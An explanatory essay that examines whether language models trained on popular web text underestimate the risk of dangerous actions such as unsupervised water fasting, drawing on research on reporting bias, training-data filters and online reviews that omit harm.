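# Do language models trained on popular web text underestimate the dangers of risky actions?

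## What exactly is the claim?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote, much of it from the web. People who took a risk and were fine may write about it more often than people who got hurt, and readers may share the happier accounts more. A model trained on this text could treat dangerous actions as safer than they are. This claim has several parts, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

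One example of a risky action is a water-only fast of a week or more, done at home without a doctor. The Star's *Does water fasting really work for weight loss?* (2024) described water fasting as a TikTok craze whose followers credit it with weight loss and better digestion. *Maybe a Long Fast Is Good for You* (2021) analysed thirty of the most-viewed diet videos on YouTube, ten of them on intermittent fasting, a milder practice in which people eat only at set times. Presenters promised mental clarity and slower ageing, and several said they got used to the hunger. Six presenters of fasting or low-carbohydrate diets mentioned effects such as weakness, anger and headaches. One presenter recommended a long fast for a very heavy person with diabetes but not for a muscular athlete.

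Clinical records look different. *Is fasting safe?* (Finnell, Saul and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 768 stays at a Californian clinic that supervises water-only fasts. Only 6.5% of the stays passed without any adverse event, and in 27.6% the worst event was severe. Two patients went to hospital and nobody died. The paper gives the hospital share as 0.002%, but two in 768 is 0.26%. Some of the severe events had little to do with fasting, since 75 of the 77 stays with severe high blood pressure involved patients who arrived with that complaint. The figures also don't measure the risk of fasting at home, because the clinic screened its patients and checked on them twice a day, and the review left out anyone who interrupted the fast with juice or broth. Smaller trials also find both benefits and harms. The University of Sydney's *Seek medical advice before attempting water-only fasting diets, experts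 warn* (2025) describes twenty people who fasted for ten days under observation. They lost 7.7% of their weight on average, reported headaches, insomnia and low blood pressure, and showed more inflammation, though the researchers had expected less.

*Prolonged Fasting as a Cause of Deep Vein Thrombosis* (Roberge, Samson and colleagues, 2023) describes a man of 59 who had completed three one-week fasts and then a two-week one, all unsupervised. The report mentions no harm from any of these. On his second two-week fast he drank nothing for the first five days, and by the end a clot was forming in the deep veins of his right leg. If he had posted about each fast as he finished it, the web would have gained four encouraging accounts before the bad one. We know about the clot because his doctors wrote it up. The doctors found no earlier report of a clot after fasting, which could mean that such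 clots are very rare or that nobody recorded the others.

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from cases that passed some filter while overlooking those that did not. Cicero tells of Diagoras, who looked at paintings of people the gods had saved from shipwreck and remarked that there were none of people who had drowned.

### How a model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In the main phase of training, developers run it over an enormous collection of documents, the training corpus, and adjust it to give more probability to the word that actually comes next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be only parts of words.) The result is a base model. Given the opening "By day five of my fast I felt", it continues as documents with such a line tend to continue. It has no particular tendency to answer questions, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026)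 gives an example of a small base model that continues an instruction as it would any other passage.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample dialogues, on people's rankings of different answers, or with rewards for answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, developers use thousands of rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

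Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a base model as an estimate of the distribution of language in its corpus, and note that any real corpus includes errors and half-truths. The worry about risky actions applies even to a corpus without errors. Everyone who wrote about a pleasant fast may have told the truth, but their accounts together can still mislead about fasting.

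A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance turn out true 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that next-word prediction should produce calibration without anybody aiming for it. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would improve its predictions of the text, and training tends to make such easy improvements. In their experiments, base models were well calibrated on several sets of questions.

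Calibration is always relative to some set of cases. If 5% of written accounts of fasts end badly, a model that gives a fast a 5% chance of ending badly is calibrated to the accounts, even if the rate among actual fasts is different. Good scores on trivia questions are weak evidence that a model's risk estimates match real outcomes, because web text is mostly accurate about trivia.

### Reporting bias, and two quantities that are easy to confuse

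The gap between how often something happens and how often people write that it happens is usually called reporting bias, a name that comes from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. They attribute this to writers leaving out what readers already know, such as that people breathe, and telling them what they are likely to find interesting.

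They also set mentions of crashes beside American transport statistics for 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of such crashes in the web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

Mile for mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

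Those mentions measure attention to a hazard. The claim about language models concerns the harm rate, P(harm | action), which is the probability of harm given that somebody takes the action. Crash stories alone cannot give this rate, because calculating it also requires the trips on which nothing went wrong. In a corpus, the corresponding figure is the share of accounts of the action in which harm follows. For example, a corpus might hold a thousand articles warning against fasting and a thousand personal accounts of fasts, 50 of which end in harm. Attention to the danger would be high, but the harm rate in the accounts would be only 5%.

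Even for outcomes, reporting bias can favor either failures or successes. Gordon and Van Durme observe that text mentions planes that crashed far more often than planes that landed, so anyone who took it at face value would greatly overestimate the danger of flying. But "won the race" appeared 66,011 times and "lost the race" only 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. The claim holds only if accounts of risky choices favor successes, as accounts of races do, and reporting bias alone does not guarantee that.

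### The four links

The full claim is a chain with four links.

1. Accounts of harm are scarcer on the web than the harm itself. The dead write nothing, and the injured may prefer not to. This link breaks if harmed people, or the relatives, doctors and journalists who tell their stories, write as readily as people who came to no harm.
2. Popularity keeps that gap or widens it. Votes, likes, shares, views and links would have to favour the happy accounts, or at least not favour the unhappy ones, where developers use such signals to choose training text. A taste for disaster stories among readers would break this link. If developers ignored popularity altogether, the gap would simply pass through unchanged.
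3. The model learns the rate in its corpus as the rate in the world. The link breaks if the model allows for who tends to write such accounts, or takes its estimate from sources that state a rate outright, as a medical review does.
4. The error survives post-training. It does not survive if further training moves the model's estimates towards the real rates, or makes the assistant so cautious that it exaggerates danger.

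The claim could hold even if harmed people wrote as much as everyone else, because their accounts could still be less popular and so make up a smaller share of what a developer collects. The later steps are necessary. A lopsided corpus makes the finished assistant underestimate the chance of harm only if the model mistakes the rate of harm in the corpus for the real rate and post-training doesn't correct the mistake.

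No published study appears to have followed the claim through all four links. Most of the evidence bears on one or two of them, and it is sometimes hard to tell which. For instance, *The most widely viewed YouTube videos with content related to multivitamins* examined 97 videos and found that 80.4% mentioned benefits, while 84.5% mentioned no risks. Because the sample contains only widely viewed videos, it can't show how much this pattern reflects what people choose to make and how much it reflects what others choose to watch. The study also concerns advice more than the outcomes of particular episodes.

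The evidence on whether post-training worsens calibration is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of instructions and responses. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, and calibration error rose by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), training by rewards alone raised one model's calibration error by 0.042, while training on worked examples and then by rewards lowered another's from 0.146 to 0.12.

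These results concern a model's confidence that its own answer is correct, not its estimate of the chance that a fast ends in hospital. The usual calibration error also ignores the direction of each gap, so a larger error could mean that danger is underestimated or overestimated. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) is more relevant because it tests knowledge of how things are distributed in the real world. In every model family it compared, the post-trained version did as well as its base model or better overall, although it did worse on some individual tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training generally worsens a model's knowledge of real frequencies, but it doesn't show whether an error already in the base model would survive post-training.

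### What it means to say that a model believes something

A model's outcome belief is the probability it gives that an action ends in harm, or in success. The term doesn't assume any view about whether models have minds. Researchers can measure an outcome belief by asking the model a question, such as how many of a hundred adults who fast for ten days at home will need medical care. They can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to a story's good and bad endings.

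Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, used the scoring method on 1,215 sentence pairs. The five models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, almost always gave a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently gave a higher probability to "The nanny tutored the boy" than to "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is more likely. Judging a risk is this second, harder kind of task. The scores also shifted with surface features of the sentences, so a story's probability reflects its wording as well as its events.

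A more basic problem is that a model's predictions about text may not show what it believes about the world. Gordon and Van Durme point out that the distorted frequencies are the right ones for some purposes. A program that parses sentences needs to know how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not how often cats meow. Similarly, a base model that gives a forum post about fasting a cheerful ending may be correctly predicting how such posts end, and it might just as correctly continue a medical case report with a blood clot. It can predict both well without treating either as a fair sample of fasts. The optimism becomes an error about the world when someone asks for the real rate of harm and the model's figure is too low.

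So the third link needs more than a cheerful corpus and a model that imitates it well. The frequencies in the text must also affect the model's estimates of fact. This can happen. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) found signs of reporting bias in what older models had learned about the colours and shapes of ordinary things. That finding doesn't establish whether the same happens with harm.

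Even for a single model, the answer can depend on how researchers measure it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared assistants with their base models in three families, asking each to produce samples from a given distribution. The assistants' samples were further from the target in all three. The average gaps were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). An assistant could therefore state the correct share of fasts that go wrong but, when asked for a hundred fasting stories, end nearly all of them happily. Researchers would find that assistant accurate if they only asked for the figure, and optimistic if they only counted endings.

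## How do votes and shares decide what a model reads?

Popularity can skew a model's training text only if developers use it, knowingly or not, to choose that text. OpenAI did so openly for GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The training text, called WebText, came from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, a site made up of forums ("subreddits") where users vote posts up or down. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that a page qualified if the post linking to it had at least three upvotes.

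Three is a low threshold, and people who voted for a post may not have read the page it linked to. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), which describes a large public archive of the site, defines a post's score as upvotes minus downvotes and notes that Reddit deliberately makes this figure inexact to hinder spam bots. Some pages near the threshold may therefore have been included or left out by chance.

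OpenAI didn't publish WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues studied OpenWebText, a public copy made by the same method. One per cent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. British and American news sites were the most common, along with blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news. The researchers say that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the text, although the ten largest domains they list add up to only about 10.6%. Even if news makes up less of the text than they say, Reddit's votes brought in a lot of journalism. Journalists often write about what went wrong, such as plane crashes, so a corpus chosen entirely by votes doesn't have to consist of cheerful personal stories.

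### The filter behind GPT-3

To train GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI also used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, most of which had no votes. OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into two groups, to distinguish text the company considered good from a random sample of the crawl. The good examples included books, Wikipedia and pages like those in WebText. OpenAI then favoured the crawled pages that most resembled these examples. A few upvotes for one article could therefore make OpenAI more likely to include a similar article that no Reddit user had seen.

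Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it is more likely to keep. They trained it to distinguish 80 million words each of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books from 240 million words of Common Crawl, and it classified about 92% of unseen text correctly. Then they ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers were useful because the researchers could match each school's postcode to census data.

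Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. Each effect was small on its own. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. All the school and neighbourhood features together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, while pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. In essays from an English-language exam, answers to a question about advertising also scored far higher than answers about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on the writers' own experiences.

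This matters because most first-hand accounts of a risky choice use "I". A filter like GPT-3's would probably remove many of them, but that alone wouldn't make a corpus understate the danger. The effect depends on the selection ratio, the chance that a harmful episode reaches the corpus divided by the chance that a harmless one does. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the fasting diaries that end well and 60% of those that end in hospital. The ratio is 1, and hospital stays are as common among the surviving diaries as among those on the web. If the filter keeps only 50% of the diaries that end in hospital, the ratio falls to 0.83 and the corpus somewhat understates the danger. Gururangan and colleagues didn't compare texts by how the events in them turned out, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

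In a test of whether the filter favors reliable sources, it gave about the same spread of scores to 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy as to 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. A polished article that is wrong about fasting could therefore easily have passed the filter.

### What open developers do now

WebText and the GPT-3 filter reflect past practice. Direct vote thresholds have since become less prominent, at least among developers who publish their methods.

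Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, includes 80 billion tokens of Reddit text. Its builders left out comments with fewer than three votes, reasoning that low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep in a thread or provoke heated argument. They also dropped short comments, posts that authors or moderators had deleted, and forums with a lot of sexual content.

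The institute's next model, OLMo 2, did not use this Reddit collection. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2 took academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia articles from Dolma, code from another collection, and web pages from DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing ways of choosing training text. Its filter also relies on votes, but in a different way.

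*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how the DCLM filter works. The builders take their good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from the highest-scoring answers on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They use random web pages as bad examples.

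They then train a fastText classifier, a simple and very fast type, on the two sets. In effect it learns a weight for each word or short phrase. The weight is positive if the phrase points towards the good examples and negative if it points towards the random pages. To judge a new page, the classifier averages the weights of everything on it. If that average is m, the probability that the page belongs with the good examples is

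P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Finally the builders rank all the pages by this probability and keep the top of the list, which for DCLM-Baseline means the best 10%.

The habits of one Reddit forum, ELI5, can help decide which pages from the rest of the web a model reads. A small blog's page that explained in a few clear paragraphs why fasting causes headaches would score well on the DCLM filter, even if nobody had voted on it, because it would read like the ELI5 answers that people voted for. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that the filter rewards most, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "ELI5" and "Edit:". Forum users type "Edit:" when they add something to an old post.

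But the voters' taste only partly survives this process. The classifier learns to distinguish popular answers from random web pages, not from unpopular answers to the same question. If ELI5 voters favoured reassuring answers over alarming ones, the classifier would pick that up only if reassuring words were also more common in its good examples than on the web as a whole. It mostly learns to recognise a clear explanation in a question-and-answer format, and the words above reflect that form rather than whether anyone got hurt.

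ELI5 is also an unlikely source of stories about risk. People go there more often to ask how fasting works than to report how their own fast went, so a diary of a ten-day fast may look unlike the good examples however the fast turned out.

Still, the recipe has spread. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a second one trained partly on documents that a language model had rated as highly educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried two classifiers, one trained on OpenHermes and ELI5 and another that used the highest-scoring part of Blu-WERP's own data as good examples. The Allen Institute again used ELI5 for *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo 2, training a new classifier on ELI5, OpenHermes and two collections of chatbot conversations.

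Olmo 3's developers use the scores differently from DCLM's. They sort web pages into 24 topics and rank each page only against others on its topic. They then discard the bottom 40% of each topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times, which increases the classifier's influence on the training data. If the best-scoring pages about fasting were slightly more positive than the rest, which nobody seems to have checked, repeating them would increase the imbalance.

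The developers decide separately how much text to include on each topic, and popularity has little influence on that decision. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and looked for the mixture that gave the best predictions on a set of test questions, including mathematics and code. The resulting mixture included much more text about science and software.

Sharing could also shape a corpus without any votes, because a widely copied story appears many times in a crawl. Olmo 3's developers cite evidence that a high number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they still removed the copies so that they could decide what to repeat. Deleting exact duplicates alone cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. This step would reduce fifty word-for-word reprints of an inspiring story about fasting to one document, but fifty retellings in different words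 would probably still count as fifty.

### Filters that don't start from votes

Developers have other ways to recognise good text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a shift from simple rules to multi-stage pipelines, some of which train a filter to imitate a language model's quality ratings. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, consists of pages that such a filter selected for their educational value.

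Such filters do about as well as DCLM's. *Organize the Web* (2025) compared small models trained on text selected by different filters. The model trained with the FineWeb-Edu filter averaged 54.2 across nine tests, and the one trained with the DCLM filter averaged 55.1. When the researchers also adjusted the balance of topics and formats, the averages were 56.2 and 56.1. So a developer could avoid Reddit's influence with little loss in performance, at least on tests like these.

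An educational filter might even reduce optimism. It would probably rank a medical review of 768 supervised fasts, with its table of complications, above a cheerful diary. But a well-organised guide to the benefits of fasting is also educational, and it may mention no harm. The test scores don't show whether the filter reduces optimism, because none of the nine tests covers how often a risky action goes wrong.

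Academic papers are a stronger reason to doubt the claim. They make up about 10% of the text that Olmo 3's developers collected and 13.6% of the text they used in the main phase of training. Doctors publish case reports because something unusual happened, often something bad, and a report doesn't need upvotes to be included in the training data. A report about the man with the blood clot could be included even if he never wrote about his fasts.

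### Social media text and votes in post-training

A company that owns a social network or licenses its posts could use votes far more heavily than any of these corpora do. In 2024 Reddit announced agreements that give Google and OpenAI access to its content. Meta has trained models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has used public posts from X, which has the same owner as xAI. Reddit posts can include their scores, as they do in the Pushshift archive. The companies haven't explained in any detail whether they use votes, likes or shares to choose which posts to train on.

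The research project *TuringAdvice* (2020) used votes to select advice from Reddit. It collected posts from people describing a personal problem, together with the replies, and skipped any post or reply with a score under 10. A reply also needed at least a tenth of the score of the highest-scoring reply to the same post. That left 616,000 replies to 188,000 posts. Unlike the DCLM filter, this method separates popular answers from unpopular ones. If replies encouraging a long fast got more upvotes than replies warning against it, encouragement would make up more of the training text.

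Votes can do the same in post-training. A forum supplies ranked pairs of answers for free, because two replies to the same question usually have different scores. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, from 2023, treats the higher-scoring Reddit reply as the one people prefer, provided that it wasn't posted earlier, when more people could have seen it. A model trained on such pairs learns directly from what voters liked, so this is the clearest way in this section for a preference for good news to reach a model. This training also requires little text, so a small share of the training data could noticeably affect the finished assistant.

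The developers of Olmo 3 use Reddit in midtraining, a stage between the main training phase and post-training. They picked forums with academic relevance and had a language model rewrite the questions and replies as multiple-choice quizzes. These quizzes make up 5.9% of the midtraining text, but only about 0.1% of everything the base model reads. The rewriting also removes much of the personal detail from people's stories.

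### How much training text could this affect?

For most models, we can't say how votes and shares decide what the model reads. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked what developers had disclosed about the training data and methods of 41 models or groups of models. Of these, 27 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model but its makers share little about how they built it. None of the 27 met the audit's standard for reporting how much text came from each type of source, and only one met the standard for naming the public datasets it used. Developers can also disclose less over time. Meta listed the sources for its first Llama model and the proportion of each, but its reports on later versions contain no equivalent list.

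A failing mark in this audit means that the documents contain too little information. It doesn't show whether the developer used votes. The audit also left out closed models, which include the most capable ones.

The open corpora give a rough idea of how much the share of text selected by votes can vary. Votes on the posts that linked to each page helped select all of WebText. In Dolma, Reddit text makes up about 2.7% of the tokens. None of the sources in Olmo 3's main training phase is a collection of upvoted posts, so the direct share there appears to be zero or close to it.

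The indirect share is much larger. Web pages make up 76.1% of the text in the main phase of Olmo 3, and all of them passed through a classifier that had learned partly from ELI5. That figure is the most text the votes could have affected, and it doesn't measure how strongly they affected it. The classifier also learned from three other sets of good examples, and it learned mostly about form. The filtering could have introduced a slight preference for happy endings across those pages, or none at all.

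A source's share of the whole corpus can also be misleading, because most text, such as computer code and mathematics papers, has nothing to do with risky choices. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 personal accounts of long fasts, and 4,000 of them come from Reddit. Votes would then have helped choose 40% of those accounts, even if Reddit supplied less than 3% of the tokens. These numbers are invented, since no developer seems to have published such a count for any risky activity. In recent open corpora, the direct form of the claim therefore applies to between none and about 3% of the text, but possibly to a much larger share of the first-hand accounts of risk.

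## Do popular accounts of risky choices leave out the harm?

We can tell whether accounts of an activity leave out harm only if we know how often the activity causes it, and for most risky choices nobody has that figure. Diets and over-the-counter medicines are easier to check because researchers have tested many of them in clinical trials and thousands of customers have reviewed them online. The trials try to follow everyone who starts the treatment, while the reviews come only from people who chose to write one.

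### Diets and pills on Amazon

De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared customer reviews of the Atkins diet, a low-carbohydrate plan, with trial results. Of the 1,359 Amazon reviews of the diet's book posted by November 2012, 587 gave both a change in weight and the time it took. Reviewers who had dieted for six months reported an average loss of about 25 kg. In three trials that gave participants the same book, the average loss over six months was about 7 kg.

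One trial's researchers also shared their data on individual participants. Of 71 people on the diet, 19 (27%) lost 10 kg or more, compared with 64 of 69 reviewers (93%). The participants had met a dietitian every week for the first eight weeks, which should have helped them lose more than people who only had the book. The exact percentage for reviewers is uncertain because a caption elsewhere in the paper lists only 41 reviews near the five- and six-month marks, but no plausible recount would close the gap.

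If a loss of under 10 kg counts as a poor result, the trial had 52 poor results and 19 good ones, while the reviews had 5 poor and 64 good. On these figures, a dieter with a poor result was about 3% as likely to appear among the reviewers as a dieter with a good one. This figure is calculated like a selection ratio, but for poor results instead of harm.

Something other than silence could explain the gap. Someone with an interest in selling the book could have planted reviews. The researchers reasoned that fakes would come in bursts, for instance around a new edition, so they split the reviews by date into ten groups covering 1996 to 2012. In every group, reviewers reported losing at least 6 kg more on average than the trial data predicted, so fakes can't explain much of the gap. Removed reviews can't explain much of it either, since Amazon publishes any review that meets its basic rules.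 The same is true of readers' taste, because the researchers didn't select reviews for their popularity.

The possibility that people gave up is harder to rule out. Someone who loses nothing in the first month may drop the diet and so have no six-month result to report. Reviewers may also have weighed more than the trial participants at the start. The 3% is therefore probably too low an estimate of how willing disappointed dieters are to write reviews. This makes little difference for a language model, since successes dominate the text either way.

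The same researchers looked at 552 reviews of four herbal or vitamin products sold to women who want to conceive. There is no strong evidence that these products work. Among reviewers who had used one for about a month, 100 of 190 (53%) reported a pregnancy. In a German study of women trying to conceive, 129 of 340 (38%) became pregnant in the first cycle. The gap was similar in the second cycle (43% against 30%) and the third (37% against 26%), though by the third the numbers were small enough that the difference could be chance. The German study had excluded couples with fertility problems, but some of the reviewers mentioned having them. The true pregnancy rate among women using these products was therefore probably below the German rate, so the reviews probably overstate it by more than these gaps suggest.

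*Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments* (de Barra, 2017) repeated the comparison with conventional products, because people may be embarrassed to admit that an unorthodox treatment failed. Users of Benecol, a chewable sweet that lowers cholesterol, reported an average fall of 45 mg/dl, compared with 14 in trials. Users of CholestOff, another cholesterol product, reported an average fall of 30, compared with 13 in trials. Reviewers of the weight-loss drug orlistat also reported larger losses than trial participants. The gap between reported and trial results was about three times the product's benefit over a control treatment for CholestOff, four times for orlistat and six times for Benecol.

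De Barra can only guess at the reasons. People whose treatment failed may not want to admit that they are still unwell or that they chose badly. Sick people may also lack the energy to write, but that is unlikely to explain the pattern for high cholesterol, which doesn't make people feel ill. The pattern may extend beyond Amazon, since the 79 of 1,596 reviews that mentioned telling friends, family or others about the product averaged about half a star higher than the rest.

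### Which part of a review persuades people?

De Barra and colleagues also ran three experiments, each with about a hundred Americans. Participants read three reviews of each of two diets and chose one diet to start. In the first experiment, one diet had typical Amazon reviews, averaging 4.4 stars. The other diet's reviews averaged 3.5 stars, matching dieters' satisfaction in a long-term study, and the researchers had edited the weight losses in them to match the trials. Participants strongly preferred the diet with the typical reviews. They did the same when the reviews differed only in how positive they were, but showed no preference when the reviews differed only in the amount of weight lost.

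Tone and outcome usually go together, since reviewers who lost more weight also gave more stars. But if people vote for posts the way participants chose diets, a filter based on votes would select for enthusiasm directly, and for good outcomes only because they are correlated with enthusiasm. The experiments don't test this, because participants chose diets rather than which reviews to share.

### Outcomes that leave no account

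If reviewers exaggerated every treatment equally, the better treatment would still have the better reputation. The mathematical model in the 2014 paper shows that selective reporting gives no such guarantee. Let d(x) be the distribution of outcomes, where a higher x is better, and let f(x) be the probability that a person with outcome x tells others about it. The model assumes that everyone is honest and that f rises with x. The average outcome that other people hear about is then

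∫ x d(x) f(x) dx ÷ ∫ d(x) f(x) dx.

The size of the distortion depends on how widely outcomes vary. If every dieter lost exactly 7 kg, the reviews would average 7 kg no matter who wrote them. When outcomes vary widely, the average can depend heavily on who writes a review. The researchers prove that for any treatment there could be a strictly worse one that has a better average reputation under some such f. "Strictly worse" here means that the treatment never offers a better chance of reaching any given level of health.

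Two imaginary fasting plans, each tried by a hundred people, show how this can happen. On the mild plan, 75 people feel better and 25 notice no change. On the harsh plan, 75 feel better and 25 end up in hospital. If everyone except the people in hospital writes about their experience, all the accounts of the harsh plan are positive, while a quarter of the accounts of the mild plan report no change. The harsh plan looks better because its harm was severe enough to keep people from writing about it.

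De Barra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bloodletting. It was most dangerous for the frailest patients, so a doctor who forgot the dead would have found the survivors he bled healthier than the survivors he didn't. Free climbing or mixing drugs could gain a good reputation in the same way if relatives and journalists didn't write about the people who died.

Popular accounts can leave out a rare harm entirely and still give a nearly accurate picture of the average outcome. If one in every hundred fasts ended in hospital and none of those patients wrote about it, the average account would look only slightly too good, but the accounts would include no hospitalizations.

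### Patients who do complain

Someone who lost 3 kg instead of 25 is disappointed but not injured. The Amazon studies therefore apply to the first link of the claim only by analogy. Injured people might behave differently, for example because they are angry or want to warn others.

Reviews of prescription drugs suggest that many popular accounts of risky choices leave out the harm. *Assessment of Web-Based Consumer Reviews as a Resource for Drug Performance* (Adusumalli, Lee and colleagues, 2015) analysed 103,411 reviews of 615 drugs on the health site WebMD. One of them, the diabetes drug pioglitazone, carries the American regulator's strictest warning because it can cause heart failure. The word "heart" appeared in 9.9% of pioglitazone reviews and in 3.1% of reviews of other diabetes drugs. One reviewer called pioglitazone a killer. In seven pairs of drugs, patients gave the lower rating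 to the drug with a strict warning, although published studies favoured it.

These reviews don't establish how often the drugs caused harm. The 9.9% comes from a word search, and some reviewers may have mentioned their hearts only because they had read the warning. If the true rate of heart trouble on pioglitazone was higher than 9.9%, the reviews still understated it. But they do show that popular accounts can include harm, and can include it more often for the more dangerous of two drugs.

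Addictive drugs were an exception. In five comparisons, patients rated an addictive drug above its competitor although the published studies didn't support this. Timing may partly explain this, since a drug such as diazepam (Valium) brings relief on the first day and dependence comes later, perhaps after the patient has posted a review.

Quinn, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Dissemination of Information on Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors on TikTok*, found complaints on social media too. They examined 99 TikTok videos about SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. Of these, 42 were negative, meaning they mentioned side effects, withdrawal or a drug that didn't work, and only 16 were positive. SSRIs are generally safe and effective, so a model that treated these videos as representative might be too negative about them.

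Complaining about a self-imposed ten-day fast means admitting a foolish decision, but complaining about an antidepressant doesn't, because people often start one on a doctor's advice. This might explain why patients complain about SSRIs while dieters keep quiet, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

### Posts about medical tests

Accounts that promote something look much more one-sided. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) studied 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that companies market to healthy people. The main danger of these tests is overdiagnosis, in which a healthy person is diagnosed with, and perhaps treated for, a condition that would never have hurt them. The researchers searched each platform with new accounts and took the top posts from users with more than a thousand followers.

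| Test | Posts | Mention a benefit | Mention a harm | Visible financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-body MRI scan | 195 | 80.5% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Blood test for many cancers | 197 | 99.0% | 30.5% | 45.2% |
| "Egg timer" hormone test | 196 | 77.6% | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Gut bacteria test | 197 | 91.4% | 6.6% | 87.8% |
| Testosterone test | 197 | 86.8% | 4.6% | 72.6% |
| All five | 982 | 87.1% | 14.7% | 68.0% |

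Of the 144 posts (14.7%) that mentioned a harm, 46 played it down, so only about one post in ten mentioned a harm without dismissing it. Of all posts, only 6.1% mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse, about half urged viewers to get the test, and 6.4% referred to scientific evidence. An earlier study found that about a third of newspaper, magazine and broadcast stories on early-detection tests mentioned harms. Journalists seem to have done better, though the two studies covered different tests.

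Financial interests partly explain why posts leave out harm. The odds that a post mentioned harm were 76% lower if its account had a clear financial interest, such as selling the test or offering a discount code. About 8% of posts with such an interest mentioned a harm, compared with roughly 28% of the others, as calculated from the published figures. Some accounts probably also had interests they didn't disclose. *The Most Popular Videos Promoting Breast Enhancement Products on TikTok* covers 85 videos. Only six disclosed a sponsor, and another 21 hinted at one through logos or comments.

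Still, more than two-thirds of the posts without a visible financial interest also left out the harms. By a similar calculation, about a third of physicians' posts mentioned a harm, against a tenth of the posts they were compared with. Some people may leave out harms because they haven't heard of them.

Overdiagnosis also distorts personal stories, which appeared in a third of the posts. A woman who has surgery to remove a harmless growth found by a scan can't tell that she didn't need the operation, and she may well post that the scan saved her life. Her account then enters the corpus as a success, even though she was harmed. Encouraging more harmed people to post would not correct this kind of error.

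These percentages show how often posts mention harm, not how often harm occurs. A model could learn the rate of harm from such posts only if they reported what happened after many individual tests, including the cases where needless treatment followed.

Weight-loss drugs have recently attracted similar posts. *Quality and reliability of semaglutide content on different Chinese short video platforms* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 607 videos about semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, on three Chinese platforms. It cites a study of Spanish-language TikTok videos about the drug, 71% of which mentioned no side effects. Attention to harm on TikTok therefore seems to vary by medicine, since posts there about another kind contain more complaints than praise.

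### Filmed stunts

A failed physical stunt can be as easy to film as a successful one. In the "Orbeez challenge", which spread on TikTok in 2022, people fired water-filled beads from toy guns, often at strangers. For *A content analysis of the Orbeez® Gel Blaster injury challenge on TikTok*, Schneider, Reedy and colleagues (2025) collected 125 videos that together had more than 255 million views. Eighteen videos mentioned a bad consequence. Trouble with the police came up in 14 and injury in only five. Fifteen videos showed a safety precaution, nearly always eye protection.

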